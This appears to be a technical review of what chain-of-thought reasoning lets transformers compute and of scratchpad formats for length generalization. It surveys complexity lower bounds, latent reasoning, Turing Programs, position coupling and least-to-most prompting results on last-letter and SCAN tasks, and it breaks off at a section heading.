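The results so far show what more steps make possible, but for someone paying by the token, the minimum number of steps a task needs matters more. Circuit classes don't help much in finding it. Parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s) and the multiplication of two numbers are both in TC0, so one pass might be enough as far as circuit depth is concerned, yet in practice transformers often need a scratchpad for them.

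Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, got sharper results by restricting each attention head to reading a single token at a time instead of an average over many. They proved that the number of written steps in such a model must grow roughly in proportion to the input's length for parity, multiplication and graph reachability (deciding whether a path leads from one point of a network to another).

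Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, instead limited how much information the model can bring together for each token. They used the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) model. Wherever the text is split in two, only two things can pass from the first part to the second when the model produces a token: a summary of *a* bits, and *b* tokens that the second part attends to. Both *a* and *b* stay the same as the input grows, and computation within each part is unlimited.

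In the majority problem, a model must decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s. When it processes the second part of the string, it needs to know how far ahead the 1s were in the first. But a summary of a bits has only 2ᵃ possible values, so if the text is long enough, two first parts with different leads must produce the same summary. Some ending then makes their correct answers differ, but the model gives the same answer to both and gets one wrong. Attending to b tokens doesn't help, because the inputs can be designed so that the model attends only to tokens the two texts share. Tomlinson and colleagues extended this argument to written steps by finding pairs of inputs for which the model would write the same chain and so give the same answer. They proved that majority needs a number of tokens at least proportional to n. The same is true of triplet matching, where the model must decide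 whether any two numbers in a list add up with the last one to a multiple of a given number. Reachability needs a number of tokens proportional to the number of connections in the network.

Some hard problems need fewer steps. If each item in a list points to another and the task is to follow the pointers, the number of steps depends on how many pointers must be followed, not on the length of the list.

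Parity is easy in BAPO but needs a long chain with one-token attention. In BAPO, one bit is enough to record whether the first part had an odd number of 1s, and BAPO doesn't count the computation needed to find that bit. Neither result is a theorem about transformers in general. A log-precision transformer could solve majority in a single pass by averaging over the whole string, so the BAPO bound applies only if real models can't reliably combine that much information.

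Tests by Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that models can't solve the three problems studied with chains that grow more slowly than the input. On all three, the number of reasoning tokens OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used grew about linearly with input length, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens. Performance dropped substantially when the token limit was too low. The models often wrote far more than the lower bounds require, so there is room to shorten the chains by some constant factor. Because each token attends to all earlier ones, total computation for a linearly growing chain grows at least with the square of the input length.

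### Steps in hidden states

A model could also feed its internal vectors back in without first turning them into words. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compared this approach with written steps. They considered Coconut, which uses the model's last vector in place of the next token, and looped transformers, which put all the output vectors through the same layers again.

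A written chain produces one result at a time, so the number of steps it needs depends on the *size* of the calculation. Because a vector can hold many results at once, the number of rounds depends only on the calculation's *depth*. For the cups, the pairing method takes only about log n rounds in hidden states, compared with about n written steps. More generally, hidden-state models with (log n)ᵏ rounds solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, which is like TC0 but with depth proportional to (log n)ᵏ. With the same number of written steps, a model can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹.

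The hidden-state model needs more parameters as the calculation grows, and a looped transformer recomputes the whole text in every round. Xu and Sato argue that the time taken is still comparable, since current hardware handles this parallel work well. Written steps also have an advantage, because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. This lets a chain of thought estimate the number of solutions to some problems where deterministic hidden-state models can't feasibly compute the exact count.

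### Which results depend on unproved conjectures

Some of these results are complete proofs, while others assume that two complexity classes are different.

| Claim | Unproved assumption |
| --- | --- |
| With log precision, one pass solves only problems in TC0 | None |
| T tokens are enough to imitate T steps of a Turing machine | None |
| With constant precision, one pass can't solve the cup game for every n | None |
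| With log precision, one pass can't solve the cup game for every n | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| About log n steps aren't enough for reachability in a network of one-way connections | TC0 doesn't contain this problem |
| About n steps aren't enough for every context-free language (the kind used to define programming languages) | Recognizing them takes more than about n² time |
| A polynomial number of steps isn't enough for the hardest problems in NP | P ≠ NP |
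| Hidden states can do more than text in the same (log n)ᵏ rounds | TCᵏ⁻¹ ≠ TCᵏ |

The third row holds because parity is a special case of the cup game. If each 1 in a string means "swap cups 1 and 2" and each 0 means "do nothing", the final order shows whether the number of 1s is odd. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that parity is not in AC0, so in the constant-precision setting, the gain from written steps doesn't depend on any conjecture.

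AI systems settled many old problems in 2026, but apparently not whether TC0 equals P. Kolaitis and Sengupta still described that question as open in August, and the major results since then don't seem to answer it. A proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would have done so, since P contains NC1. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists OpenAI's October proof that randomness adds nothing to computation in logarithmic memory, but that proof shows two classes are equal and doesn't separate any. In November, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it implies no separation of the ordinary Boolean classes.

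A result about Boolean circuits came closer. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that an OpenAI model proved that checking a list for duplicates takes more than a linear number of gates, by a factor of a power of log n. Separating TC0 from NC1 would require proving a much larger gap, in which a problem in NC1 needs more than *any* polynomial number of gates at fixed depth. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), Fortnow wrote that he believes P and NP differ and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

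The row for context-free languages did change. The classic fast method for recognizing these languages takes as long as multiplying two n-by-n matrices. The OpenAI paper that contains the result about duplicates also proved that the exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so the method now takes about n^2.25 steps. Faster multiplication won't bring that down to n², though some other method might.

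### What a model can express and what it learns

The positive results all prove that some set of weights lets a transformer solve the problem. The theorists choose these weights by hand. The results don't establish whether training would find them, or whether weights learned on short games would work for longer ones.

The evidence so far is mixed. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on large amounts of synthetic data for four tasks. One was modular addition, which is in TC0. A single layer without written steps was enough for its simplest case, parity. Theorists believe the other three tasks, combining permutations, repeated squaring, and evaluating a circuit, have to be done in sequence. On these, the models needed many layers or failed without written steps, but succeeded with them once they had more than a few layers. These results match the theory well, but each model was trained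 for one task, with correct steps to learn from.

Large general models do worse. Yiu (2026, *The Deterministic Horizon*) tested twelve models on tasks that require tracking a changing state. Without tools, accuracy fell below 50% at depths between 19 and 31. On a permutation test similar to the cups example, models using a chain of thought scored 17% to 42%, while models that could use tools scored 76% to 94%. Fine-tuning on chains of the ideal length added less than three percentage points, which Yiu takes as a sign of a limit in the architecture.

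That reading seems too strong. The proofs show that an idealized transformer with one written step per swap can play the cup game at any length. A failure after 30 steps would therefore have to come from something the proofs leave out, such as small errors or what the model has learned. The fine-tuning result shows that this particular training didn't help. In Rahmani's tests of the Code World Model, which were in effect a cup game with five variables, the model stayed accurate far beyond 30 rearrangements when it had to track only the values.

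Written steps also help with questions that need just two facts. Limited depth can't explain this, since a model with dozens of layers has enough of them for two lookups. *Why Think Step by Step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) offers a statistical explanation. Training text tends to mention closely related things together. Many documents link a city to its country and many others link the country to its currency, but few link the city directly to the currency. The model therefore learns the first two links well and the direct link between city and currency badly.

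Suppose A influences B and B influences C, each is true half the time, and the training data contain only the pairs A, B and B, C. If each variable matches the one before it 90% of the time, then the right probability of C given A is

P(C | A) = P(C | B) P(B | A) + P(C | not B) P(not B | A) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The model has never seen A and C together, so if it answers directly, it has little to go on except C's overall frequency, 0.5. If it writes down B first, it uses only the two links it has learned, and its answers average 0.82 over many attempts. Prystawski and colleagues proved that this gap exists for a simple chain of variables. They then trained language models on data from larger networks, showing only some of the variables in each sample. Intermediate steps helped only when the variables that appeared together strongly influenced each other. Models that were trained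 on this local data and wrote out steps also needed much less training than models shown every variable at once.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. Under the statistical account, there is no reason to write intermediate steps if the training data already link the question directly to the answer. In the cup game, however, even unlimited data about long games wouldn't remove the need for depth if TC0 and NC1 are different.

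## Scratchpad format and problems longer than the training examples

A model that has learned scratchpad addition from eight-digit sums usually can't add eighty-digit numbers, even though each step is equally easy at any length. Nye and colleagues saw only a modest improvement, on sums one or two digits longer than those in training. Failure on longer sums is consistent with the proofs about cups and circuits, which show only that some set of weights works at every length. Training on short problems rewards any weights that solve them, even if those weights fail on longer problems.

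As sums get longer, it becomes harder for the model to find the digits it needs next, copy the rest correctly, and stop after the right number of steps. It rarely gets the arithmetic wrong, because adding two digits and a carry has only 200 cases, and the short sums in training cover them all.

### Finding the place, copying and stopping

In a sum of two eight-digit numbers, with one token per digit and a plus sign between them, the numbers' final digits are nine tokens apart. With fifty-digit numbers they are 51 tokens apart, a distance that did not occur in training. A transformer's positional encoding indicates where each token is, either as a position in the text or as a distance from other tokens. If a longer problem contains positions or distances that were absent from training, the model has not learned how to handle them.

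Many scratchpads repeat the remaining digits on every line, so the model has to copy them accurately. Transformers tend to copy by finding an earlier occurrence of the token they just wrote and writing the token that followed it. This works if every token in the string is different, but in 3 7 1 7 5, the first 7 is followed by 1 and the second by 5. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) tested this with small transformers trained from scratch. After training on strings of up to 40 tokens, all different, the models copied strings of 50 perfectly. When the strings contained only two symbols, the models failed on strings longer than those in training.

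In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) isolated the problem of when to stop. The input described 24 points joined by arrows into loops, and the model had to determine whether one point could be reached from another, using a scratchpad to list the points along the way. The list always took 6 steps in training and 12 in the test. The input was the same size in both, so it contained no unfamiliar positions. The model soon solved the 6-step problems perfectly but failed on the 12-step ones, because it had learned the number of steps along with the method.

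### Five parts of a step

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, asked whether a good scratchpad makes the choice of positional encoding unimportant. They trained models of 107 million parameters from scratch, with four common encodings and with none. Without scratchpads, the models with no encoding did best overall on ten tasks. Such a model can still infer the order of the text because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, if the fiftieth token spreads its attention evenly, the first token gets a share of 1/50, which reveals the fiftieth token's position. Rotary encoding, which Meta's LLaMA models use, did poorly.

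For the scratchpads, the team divided each step into five parts and switched them on and off. This is the first step for 53726 + 1917:

| Part of the step | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Input | the digits 6 and 7 |
| Computation | (6 + 7 + carry) mod 10 = 13 mod 10 |
| Output | 3 |
| Updated variable | the carry becomes 1 |
| Remaining input | 5372 + 191 |

In tests on six tasks, including sorting, parity and polynomials, the scratchpad helped with problems longer than the training examples only in addition, whichever parts it included. Even in addition, the positional encoding mattered. The two best kinds of model, those with no positional encoding and those with a learned bias for each distance, attended both to the current step and to the distant input. Models with an encoding that favors recent tokens attended mostly to the current step.

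These models learned each task from scratch, which probably exaggerates the effect of position encoding. Kazemnejad and colleagues later pretrained three models of about a billion parameters on code, using texts of 1,024 tokens. In preliminary tests, fine-tuning them on the same tasks gave identical results whatever the encoding, because the problems were much shorter than the pretraining texts. Unfamiliar positions are therefore less of an obstacle for a large pretrained model, at least until its written steps run longer than its training texts.

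### Which scratchpads help and which do harm

Zhou and colleagues proposed a criterion for predicting when a transformer will handle longer inputs. It uses RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. The language has no loops, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. A program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous position, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

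"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" conjectures that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths. With a scratchpad, the program has to produce only the next token, given everything written so far.

Counting from one number to another meets both conditions. Models trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of up to 150. When all the training sequences had the same length, the models did not generalize at all, presumably because a cruder rule was enough to fit them.

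Parity fails the test without a scratchpad, as the obvious method needs a loop over the bits. Trained models did no better than chance on strings five or more tokens longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues then put a letter before each bit as a label and had the model write down only the 1s, with a running result:

- The input `a0 b0 c1 d1 e0` contains two 1s, labelled c and d.
- The scratchpad is `+ c − d +`, where + means an even number of 1s so far and − an odd number.

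To continue after the label c, the model finds c in the input, looks for the next label followed by a 1, and flips the sign. It can search by label instead of counting positions, and it never has to loop within a forward pass. Once the training strings reached 40 bits, every model was perfect on 50-bit strings.

Addition shows the effect of the training data. With labels on the digits and the answer written from right to left, each step needs only the two digits being added and the carry, which the model can work out from the previous two digits and the answer digit they produced. Most models trained on more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers with the longest possible chain of carries, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. With the answer written from left to right, the first digit may depend on a carry from the far end. Models trained on random sums, which seldom have long chains of carries, failed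 at this. When the training data included many sums with long chains, models learned left-to-right addition too.

A scratchpad can also make an easy task harder. In the mode task, a model must name the most frequent symbol in a string, drawn from an alphabet of 52. Attention is good at this kind of averaging, and a short program can do the task in a single pass. Without a scratchpad, models trained on strings of up to 10 symbols were right about half the time on strings of 60. Zhou and colleagues then added a scratchpad that required sorting, which looks natural to a person but has no short RASP-L program. Training became much slower, and accuracy on longer strings fell, even for the final answer alone. A simpler scratchpad without sorting had a similar effect.

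The criterion explains these cases well, but it is hard to apply to a new one. Finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable, so in practice researchers call a task "hard" when they couldn't write a short program for it. The conjecture also doesn't predict how far a model will generalize. Abbe and colleagues doubt that a short program is always easy to learn, because a large transformer starts with random weights that mix many computations.

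### The inductive scratchpad

The model that always took six steps could see its whole scratchpad, so it could pick up on how many steps it had written. Abbe and colleagues removed this information. In their inductive scratchpad, each state s[i] depends only on the question Q and the state before it:

s[i] = g(Q, s[i−1]).

The model only has to learn one function, g, which applies at every step. The format puts a special marker between states. An attention mask hides all the states except the latest, and the positions are renumbered as if each new state came second, so the fortieth step looks the same to the model as the second.

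Their parity format spreads the bits over a fixed number of places with random gaps. Take the input `_01_10_0__1_`, which has twelve places numbered from 0 to 11:

| State | Place | Bit | Parity so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 12 (end) | none | 1 |

The model needs only the input and state 3 to write state 4. The first bit after place 4 is a 0 at place 5, so the model leaves the parity at 0. It stops when there are no more bits, so the state contains the signal to stop.

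In the experiments, the input always had 60 places, and training used up to 30 bits scattered among them with gaps in between. The model had therefore seen every place number before the test and only had to take more steps than in training. This makes the task easier than it sounds, and the fixed input size limits it to 60 bits. On the task with the loops of arrows, the inductive scratchpad generalized from 6 steps to 12.

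### Turing Programs

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, looked for a format that would suit any algorithm. A Turing machine changes one cell of its tape at a time, so each state of the tape is nearly a copy of the one before. A Turing Program is a scratchpad written in the same way. For 4324 + 139, it looks like this:

| Line | Meaning |
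| --- | --- |
| `432e+13j(1,3)` | 4 + 9 = 13: carry 1, answer so far 3 |
| `43c+1d(0,63)` | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6: carry 0, answer so far 63 |
| `4d+b(0,463)` | 3 + 1 = 4: carry 0, answer so far 463 |
| `e+^(0,4463)` | 4 and nothing else: carry 0, answer 4463 |

Letters replace the digits in use, with a to j standing for 0 to 9, so e is a 4 and j is a 9. They mark the model's place in each number. On the next line, those digits are gone and letters replace the digits one place to the left.

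Everything else is copying, which repeated digits make difficult. Matching a run of several tokens instead of a single one solves this, because a 7 may occur many times in a long number but 4 1 7 is much rarer. Hou and colleagues used an encoding called Hard-ALiBi, which restricts some attention heads to the nearest few tokens and gives the others no positional information. The restricted heads can pick up the current run, and the others can search for it anywhere in the text. They also proved that a short RASP program can imitate a Turing machine in this way for a very long time, provided that no run of a certain length occurs twice.

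With this encoding, a 150-million-parameter model trained on numbers of up to 50 digits added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy. Other encodings did much worse with the same scratchpad. During the test, the model had access to only about the last 500 tokens, but it did not need the original question because every line of the scratchpad contains the digits still to add.

However, the format takes roughly 16,000 tokens for a 100-digit sum, compared with about 100 for the answer alone. Results also varied between training runs, and Hou and colleagues say that such cumbersome working may have little practical use. The claim that the method is universal rests partly on tests with randomly generated Turing machines, in which the model predicted single steps on tapes two to three times longer than in training. It did not have to run those machines from start to finish.

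### Position coupling

Another approach, position coupling, gives the same position number to tokens that belong together. For the parity of 0101, the scratchpad is 0110, which gives the parity after each bit. The four input bits have positions 2, 3, 4 and 5, and so do the scratchpad bits. To write the next bit, the model combines its last result with the input bit at the matching position. During training, the numbering starts at a random point so that the model also learns the higher numbers it will need for longer inputs.

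In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) combined this with a scratchpad of running totals. For 57 + 48 + 96, the model writes 000, 750, 501 and 102, the totals 0, 57, 105 and 201 padded to three digits and reversed. Each token has two position numbers, one for the digit's place value and one for which number in the list it belongs to.

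Position coupling and the scratchpad solve different problems. Without a scratchpad, the model must combine one digit from every number in the list to produce a digit of the answer. Cho and colleagues found that a model adding eleven numbers this way attended to eleven places at once. With a scratchpad of running totals, the model has to attend to only a few tokens, however long the list is, and it can use the position numbers to find them. Neither technique was enough alone. Position coupling without a scratchpad scored close to zero outside the training range, and the same scratchpad with other encodings failed on 13 numbers of 13 digits.

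| Method | Task | Largest in training | Largest in test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inductive scratchpad, random gaps | Parity | 30 bits | 50 to 55 bits, depending on the run |
| Inductive scratchpad, random gaps | Addition | 10 digits | 18 digits |
| Inductive scratchpad, shifted numbers | Addition | 4 digits | 26 digits |
| Turing Program | Addition | 50 digits | 100 digits (98%) |
| Turing Program | Multiplication by a 3-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits (97%) |
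| Position coupling and scratchpad | Adding a list | 10 numbers of 10 digits | 30 numbers of 30 digits (at least 90% with the best model) |
| Position coupling and scratchpad | Multiplication | 10 by 10 digits | 20 by 15 digits (about 79%) |

The models, input formats and accuracy thresholds differ between rows, so the rows aren't a ranking. In every row, the researchers used their knowledge of the algorithm to design the states and to mark the model's place. Cho and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, which works only for tasks with a known structure and required them to design each format largely by intuition.

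### When proofs serve as the scratchpad

Addition follows the same routine every time, whereas in a logical proof the next step depends on the statement. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) studied this harder case with PITA, a collection of more than 23 million statements built from "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". The model has to say whether a statement is true. Each statement comes with a proof of the correct answer in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The proof alternates between commands and descriptions of what remains to be shown, and it includes the dead ends of the search that produced it.

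Tong and colleagues fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families in two ways. One version learned to write the proof and then the verdict, and the other learned to write only the verdict. They trained the models on statements whose proofs were at or below the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

They did this for four sets of statements that differ in depth and breadth. Depth is the number of distinct states a proof passes through, including dead ends. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size, ignoring changes of variable names.

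| Set | Statements | Shape | Better on longer proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Any combination | Broadest, fairly shallow | Usually the proof version |
| Implication | Only "if … then" | Broad, fairly shallow | Usually the proof version |
| Or | Whether a given statement occurs in a chain of "or"s | Narrowest | Direct answers |
| Pigeonhole | Whether pigeons can fit into limited sets of holes | Narrow, by far the deepest | Direct answers, by up to 50 points |

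The 50-point gap was for a 7-billion-parameter model, the largest the team could train on the pigeonhole set. The paper's title refers to the shapes of these sets. Proofs helped on sets shaped like a round boule and hurt on those shaped like a baguette. The advantage on the broad sets was clearest for larger models.

On deep problems, the models that wrote proofs often failed to finish and so gave no verdict. They generally gave fewer wrong verdicts, so wrong verdicts do not seem to be the main cause of the losses. Some of their correct verdicts followed invalid proofs.

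The result for the "or" set fits the criterion of Zhou and colleagues. Checking whether something occurs in a list is a single search, which attention can do in one pass, so a written proof makes the output longer with little benefit. The pigeonhole result is more surprising, because these proofs can be exponentially long and written steps should help with such problems. But a verdict is only one bit, and in a narrow family of statements a model may be able to predict it from regularities much simpler than a proof.

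Tong and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a one-layer transformer. In their task, symbols form B separate chains of D symbols each, and the model must say whether one symbol leads to another. The written trace lists the whole chain containing the second symbol, so the model only has to check whether the first is in it. At distances longer than those in training, the accuracy of direct answers fell roughly as 1/B² as the number of chains grew, while accuracy with the trace stayed high regardless of the number of chains.

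On long chains, the model did worse with a trace than with direct answers. If H is the length of the model's vectors, the longest chains it could learn grew in proportion to H with direct answers but only to √H with a trace. The model averages over the L tokens in its input, and the evidence for "yes" is that one symbol occurs twice. The repeat raises that symbol's share of the average from 1/L to 2/L, a small difference when L is large. Tong and colleagues estimate that accuracy with a trace can't exceed 1/2 by more than an amount proportional to √H/L.

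This small model never had to work out when to stop, because every trace listed a complete chain and therefore had the same length in training and testing. When the team let the trace end as soon as it reached the first symbol, the model generalized much worse. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the poorer performance on long chains therefore has a different cause from the unfinished proofs in PITA.

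All the PITA models learned to imitate fixed proofs. Reasoning models develop their own intermediate steps through reinforcement learning, so the 50-point loss may not apply to them.

### A proof that training can succeed

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that gradient descent, the standard training method, finds weights that let a transformer track a changing state by writing out intermediate steps. They also proved that these weights work on problems longer than the training examples.

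The problems are chains of assignments. On a dial numbered 0 to 5, a problem might be: *b* is *a* turned by 2, *c* is *b* turned by 5, and *a* is 1. The model writes *a* = 1, *b* = 3, *c* = 2. Each variable has its own name, so after writing *b* = 3 the model can find the next instruction by searching for *b*.

How far the method generalizes depends on the instructions. When the instructions are turns of a dial, exactly one turn leads from any position to any other. In that case, a model trained on one- and two-step problems can solve problems of up to about dᶜ steps, where d is the size of its vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c were 0.5, a vocabulary of 10,000 would allow about 100 steps.

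In another task, the model tracks one of five cups while each instruction rearranges all five in any order. Of the 120 possible rearrangements, 24 move a cup from position 1 to position 3. The model can therefore get the right answer in training while attending partly to the wrong instruction, so it learns to focus its attention less sharply. Longer problems contain more wrong instructions, which draw attention away from the right one, and the model generalizes only to a fixed multiple of the training length. Huang and colleagues proved that repeated self-training overcomes this limit. The model solves problems twice as long, trains on its own solutions, and doubles the length again. Their experiments with a six-position dial and with rearrangements of five objects agreed with the theory.

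The theorem's conditions are strict. The transformer has a single layer and no positional encoding, most of its attention weights stay at zero, and training teaches it to apply an instruction before it learns to find one. The theorem concerns accuracy on each step given the correct earlier steps, and it doesn't require the model to decide when to stop, which is where many of the long proofs in PITA failed.

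## Least-to-most prompting: the method and its original results

The scratchpad formats that let models solve longer problems all required training, often from scratch. Least-to-most prompting has the same goal but uses an existing model and a few exemplars. Zhou and colleagues called the goal easy-to-hard generalization, meaning that the model should solve problems harder than any exemplar in its prompt. They tested it on a letter puzzle, a small command language, questions about written passages, and math word problems. Their main results come from code-davinci-002, a 2022 code model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family.

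Least-to-most prompting outscored chain-of-thought prompting by more than 80 percentage points on the command language, but its lead on the word problems disappeared once the team had tuned both prompts. Much of the difference between these two results is due to what the prompts contained.

### The two stages, step by step

Each stage has its own fixed exemplars, which a person writes in advance: set D for splitting problems and set S for solving subproblems. For a new question Q, a program outside the model then does the following:

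1. It sends the model D followed by Q, gets back a list of subproblems q₁, …, qₖ, and adds Q to the end as qₖ₊₁.
2. For each qᵢ in turn, it sends S, then any earlier subproblems with their answers (q₁, a₁, …, qᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁), then qᵢ. The model replies with aᵢ.
3. It returns aₖ₊₁ as the answer to Q.

A question with k subproblems therefore takes k + 2 requests. If the question comes with a passage or a story, that text goes before the subproblems.

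The program also determines when the process stops, which is at the end of the list. Models with scratchpads had to produce their own stopping point, and on long problems it was often wrong. But the program doesn't check the answers, so a mistake in a₁ stays in every later prompt.

For some tasks, the two stages can merge into one pass. In the exemplar for this version, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The worked solution lists two questions (how many does Anna have, and how many do they have together?), then answers them in order, with 7 and 12. After the model does the same for a new problem, a short second request gets it to state the final answer. This saves requests, but Zhou and colleagues saw no gain in accuracy from it.

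### Last letters

In the letter puzzle, the input is a list of words and the correct output is their last letters joined together, so "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". Both methods got two exemplars, one with two words and one with three. This is how each would work through the three-word list, after a first exemplar showing that "think, machine" gives "ke":

| Method | Working |
| --- | --- |
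| Chain of thought | The last letters are k, e and g. Joining k, e and g gives keg. |
| Least-to-most prompting | "think, machine" gives ke. The last letter of "learning" is g. Joining ke and g gives keg. |

The only difference is that chain-of-thought prompting starts again from the first word, while least-to-most prompting reuses "ke", the answer for the first two words. The subproblems are the first two words of the list, then the first three, and so on up to the whole list, so a twelve-word list has eleven subproblems. The exemplar shows how to extend the answer for any list to a list one word longer. The method resembles the inductive scratchpad of Abbe and colleagues, where each state depends only on the question and the previous state.

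For each length, the team made 500 test lists from about 9,700 common English words. All the test lists were longer than the lists in the exemplars.

| Prompt | 4 words (%) | 6 words (%) | 8 words (%) | 10 words (%) | 12 words (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chain of thought, 2 unrelated lists | 89.4 | 75.0 | 51.8 | 39.8 | 33.6 |
| Chain of thought, same 2 lists as least-to-most | 84.2 | 69.2 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 31.8 |
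| Chain of thought, 8 lists | 91.0 | 79.8 | 56.8 | 46.8 | 38.4 |
| Least-to-most, 2 lists | 94.0 | 88.4 | 83.0 | 76.4 | 74.0 |
| Least-to-most, 4 lists | 96.0 | 92.0 | 84.6 | 80.2 | 76.6 |

This is the best-controlled comparison in the paper. With the same two example lists in both prompts, chain-of-thought accuracy falls from 84.2% to 31.8% as the test lists grow, while least-to-most accuracy falls from 94.0% to 74.0%. The choice of examples can't explain the gap, since chain of thought did only slightly better with its own example lists. Too few examples can't explain it either, since chain of thought reached only 38.4% on twelve-word lists even with eight examples in a 573-token prompt. The least-to-most prompt that scored 74.0% used 123 tokens.

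Zhou and colleagues printed five chain-of-thought failures, one for each list length. In all five, the model named every last letter correctly but joined them incorrectly. For "pattern, vote, afterwards, solemn", it found n, e, s and n but joined them as "ness". Least-to-most prompting makes this step easier because the model adds one letter at a time to a string it already has.

Least-to-most prompting still usually fails at the joining step. The team examined 20 failures on twelve-word lists, from the prompt with two exemplars, and found 19 joining errors. Typically the model dropped or repeated a letter, as when it joined "dte" and "w" and got "dte". On four-word lists, 7 of 20 failures occurred because the model treated the first word as a list it had already solved, so it took "er" from "upper" instead of "r". These errors disappeared when the prompt had four exemplars.

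The experiment does not show whether sending a separate request for each subproblem matters, because least-to-most prompting also differs from chain of thought in reusing earlier results. A chain-of-thought prompt that built the string gradually within a single reply (k, ke, keg) would test this, but the experiment did not include one.

The puzzle also barely tests the first stage, because every list splits the same way and, as the team pointed out, a simple script can do the splitting.

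The benefit depended on the model. In a smaller test of 100 lists, the related model text-davinci-002, given four exemplars, scored 66% on twelve-word lists with least-to-most prompting and 14% with chain of thought. The older code-davinci-001 scored only 19.6% on four-word lists and 0.1% on twelve-word lists, even with least-to-most prompting. Some models, such as text-curie-001, could not reliably copy an earlier result into the next answer, which the method requires.

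### SCAN, a small command language

The most striking result came from SCAN, a benchmark that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). The task is to translate simplified English commands into sequences of actions. A few words combine into more than 20,000 commands, each with exactly one correct translation.

| Command | Actions | What it illustrates |
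| --- | --- | --- |
| run left and walk | TURN_LEFT RUN WALK | "left" puts a turn before the action |
| look thrice after jump | JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK | "thrice" repeats, and "after" reverses the order |
| look opposite right | TURN_RIGHT TURN_RIGHT LOOK | "opposite" turns twice before the action |
| jump around left | TURN_LEFT JUMP, four times | "around" acts after each of four turns |

SCAN tests compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A person who knows what "jump around left" and "thrice" mean can work out "jump around left thrice" without having seen it, but the neural networks of the time mostly couldn't. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that in Lake and Baroni's original experiments, recurrent networks were almost perfect when the test commands were a random sample, but did very badly when the test required longer action sequences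 or new uses of a word learned in isolation.

The length split is the hardest version. According to *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), the training set has 16,990 commands that produce at most 22 actions, and the test set has 3,920 commands that produce longer outputs, up to 48 actions. Lake and Baroni's best network got 20.8% of the test commands right. Much of the difficulty comes from one pattern, an action followed by "around left thrice" or "around right thrice". This pattern alone produces 24 actions, so it never appears in the training set, but it occurs in about 80% of the test commands.

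For least-to-most prompting, Zhou and colleagues wrote eight exemplars that split a command into shorter ones and fourteen that translate commands into actions. The translations use a Python-like notation, in which "look twice" becomes "LOOK" * 2, because the full action sequences would have taken up too much of the 2,048 tokens that models could typically accept. Given "jump around left thrice and walk opposite right", code-davinci-002 listed four shorter commands and then built up the answer:

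| Subproblem | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| jump left | TURN_LEFT + JUMP |
| jump around left | (TURN_LEFT + JUMP) * 4 |
| jump around left thrice | (TURN_LEFT + JUMP) * 4 * 3 |
| walk opposite right | TURN_RIGHT * 2 + WALK |
| the whole command | (TURN_LEFT + JUMP) * 4 * 3 + TURN_RIGHT * 2 + WALK |

A script then expanded the last line into 27 actions. The chain-of-thought prompt used the same fourteen translations and their explanations but had no examples of splitting commands. The direct-answer prompt had the fourteen commands and their translations without explanations.

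| Prompt | code-davinci-001 (%) | text-davinci-002, 100 commands (%) | code-davinci-002 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | 0.4 | 6.0 | 16.7 |
| Chain of thought | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 |
| Least-to-most | 60.7 | 76.0 | 99.7 |

With code-davinci-002, least-to-most prompting failed on only 13 commands in the length split, and it did equally well on the other splits. The team read more than 100 of the correct solutions and found none with wrong working. In 7 of the 13 failures, the model treated "after" as "and", which put the actions in the wrong order. In the other 6, it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" to a command with "around". For "run around right thrice", for example, it repeated the turn and the run 9 times instead of 12.

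### What the SCAN result depends on

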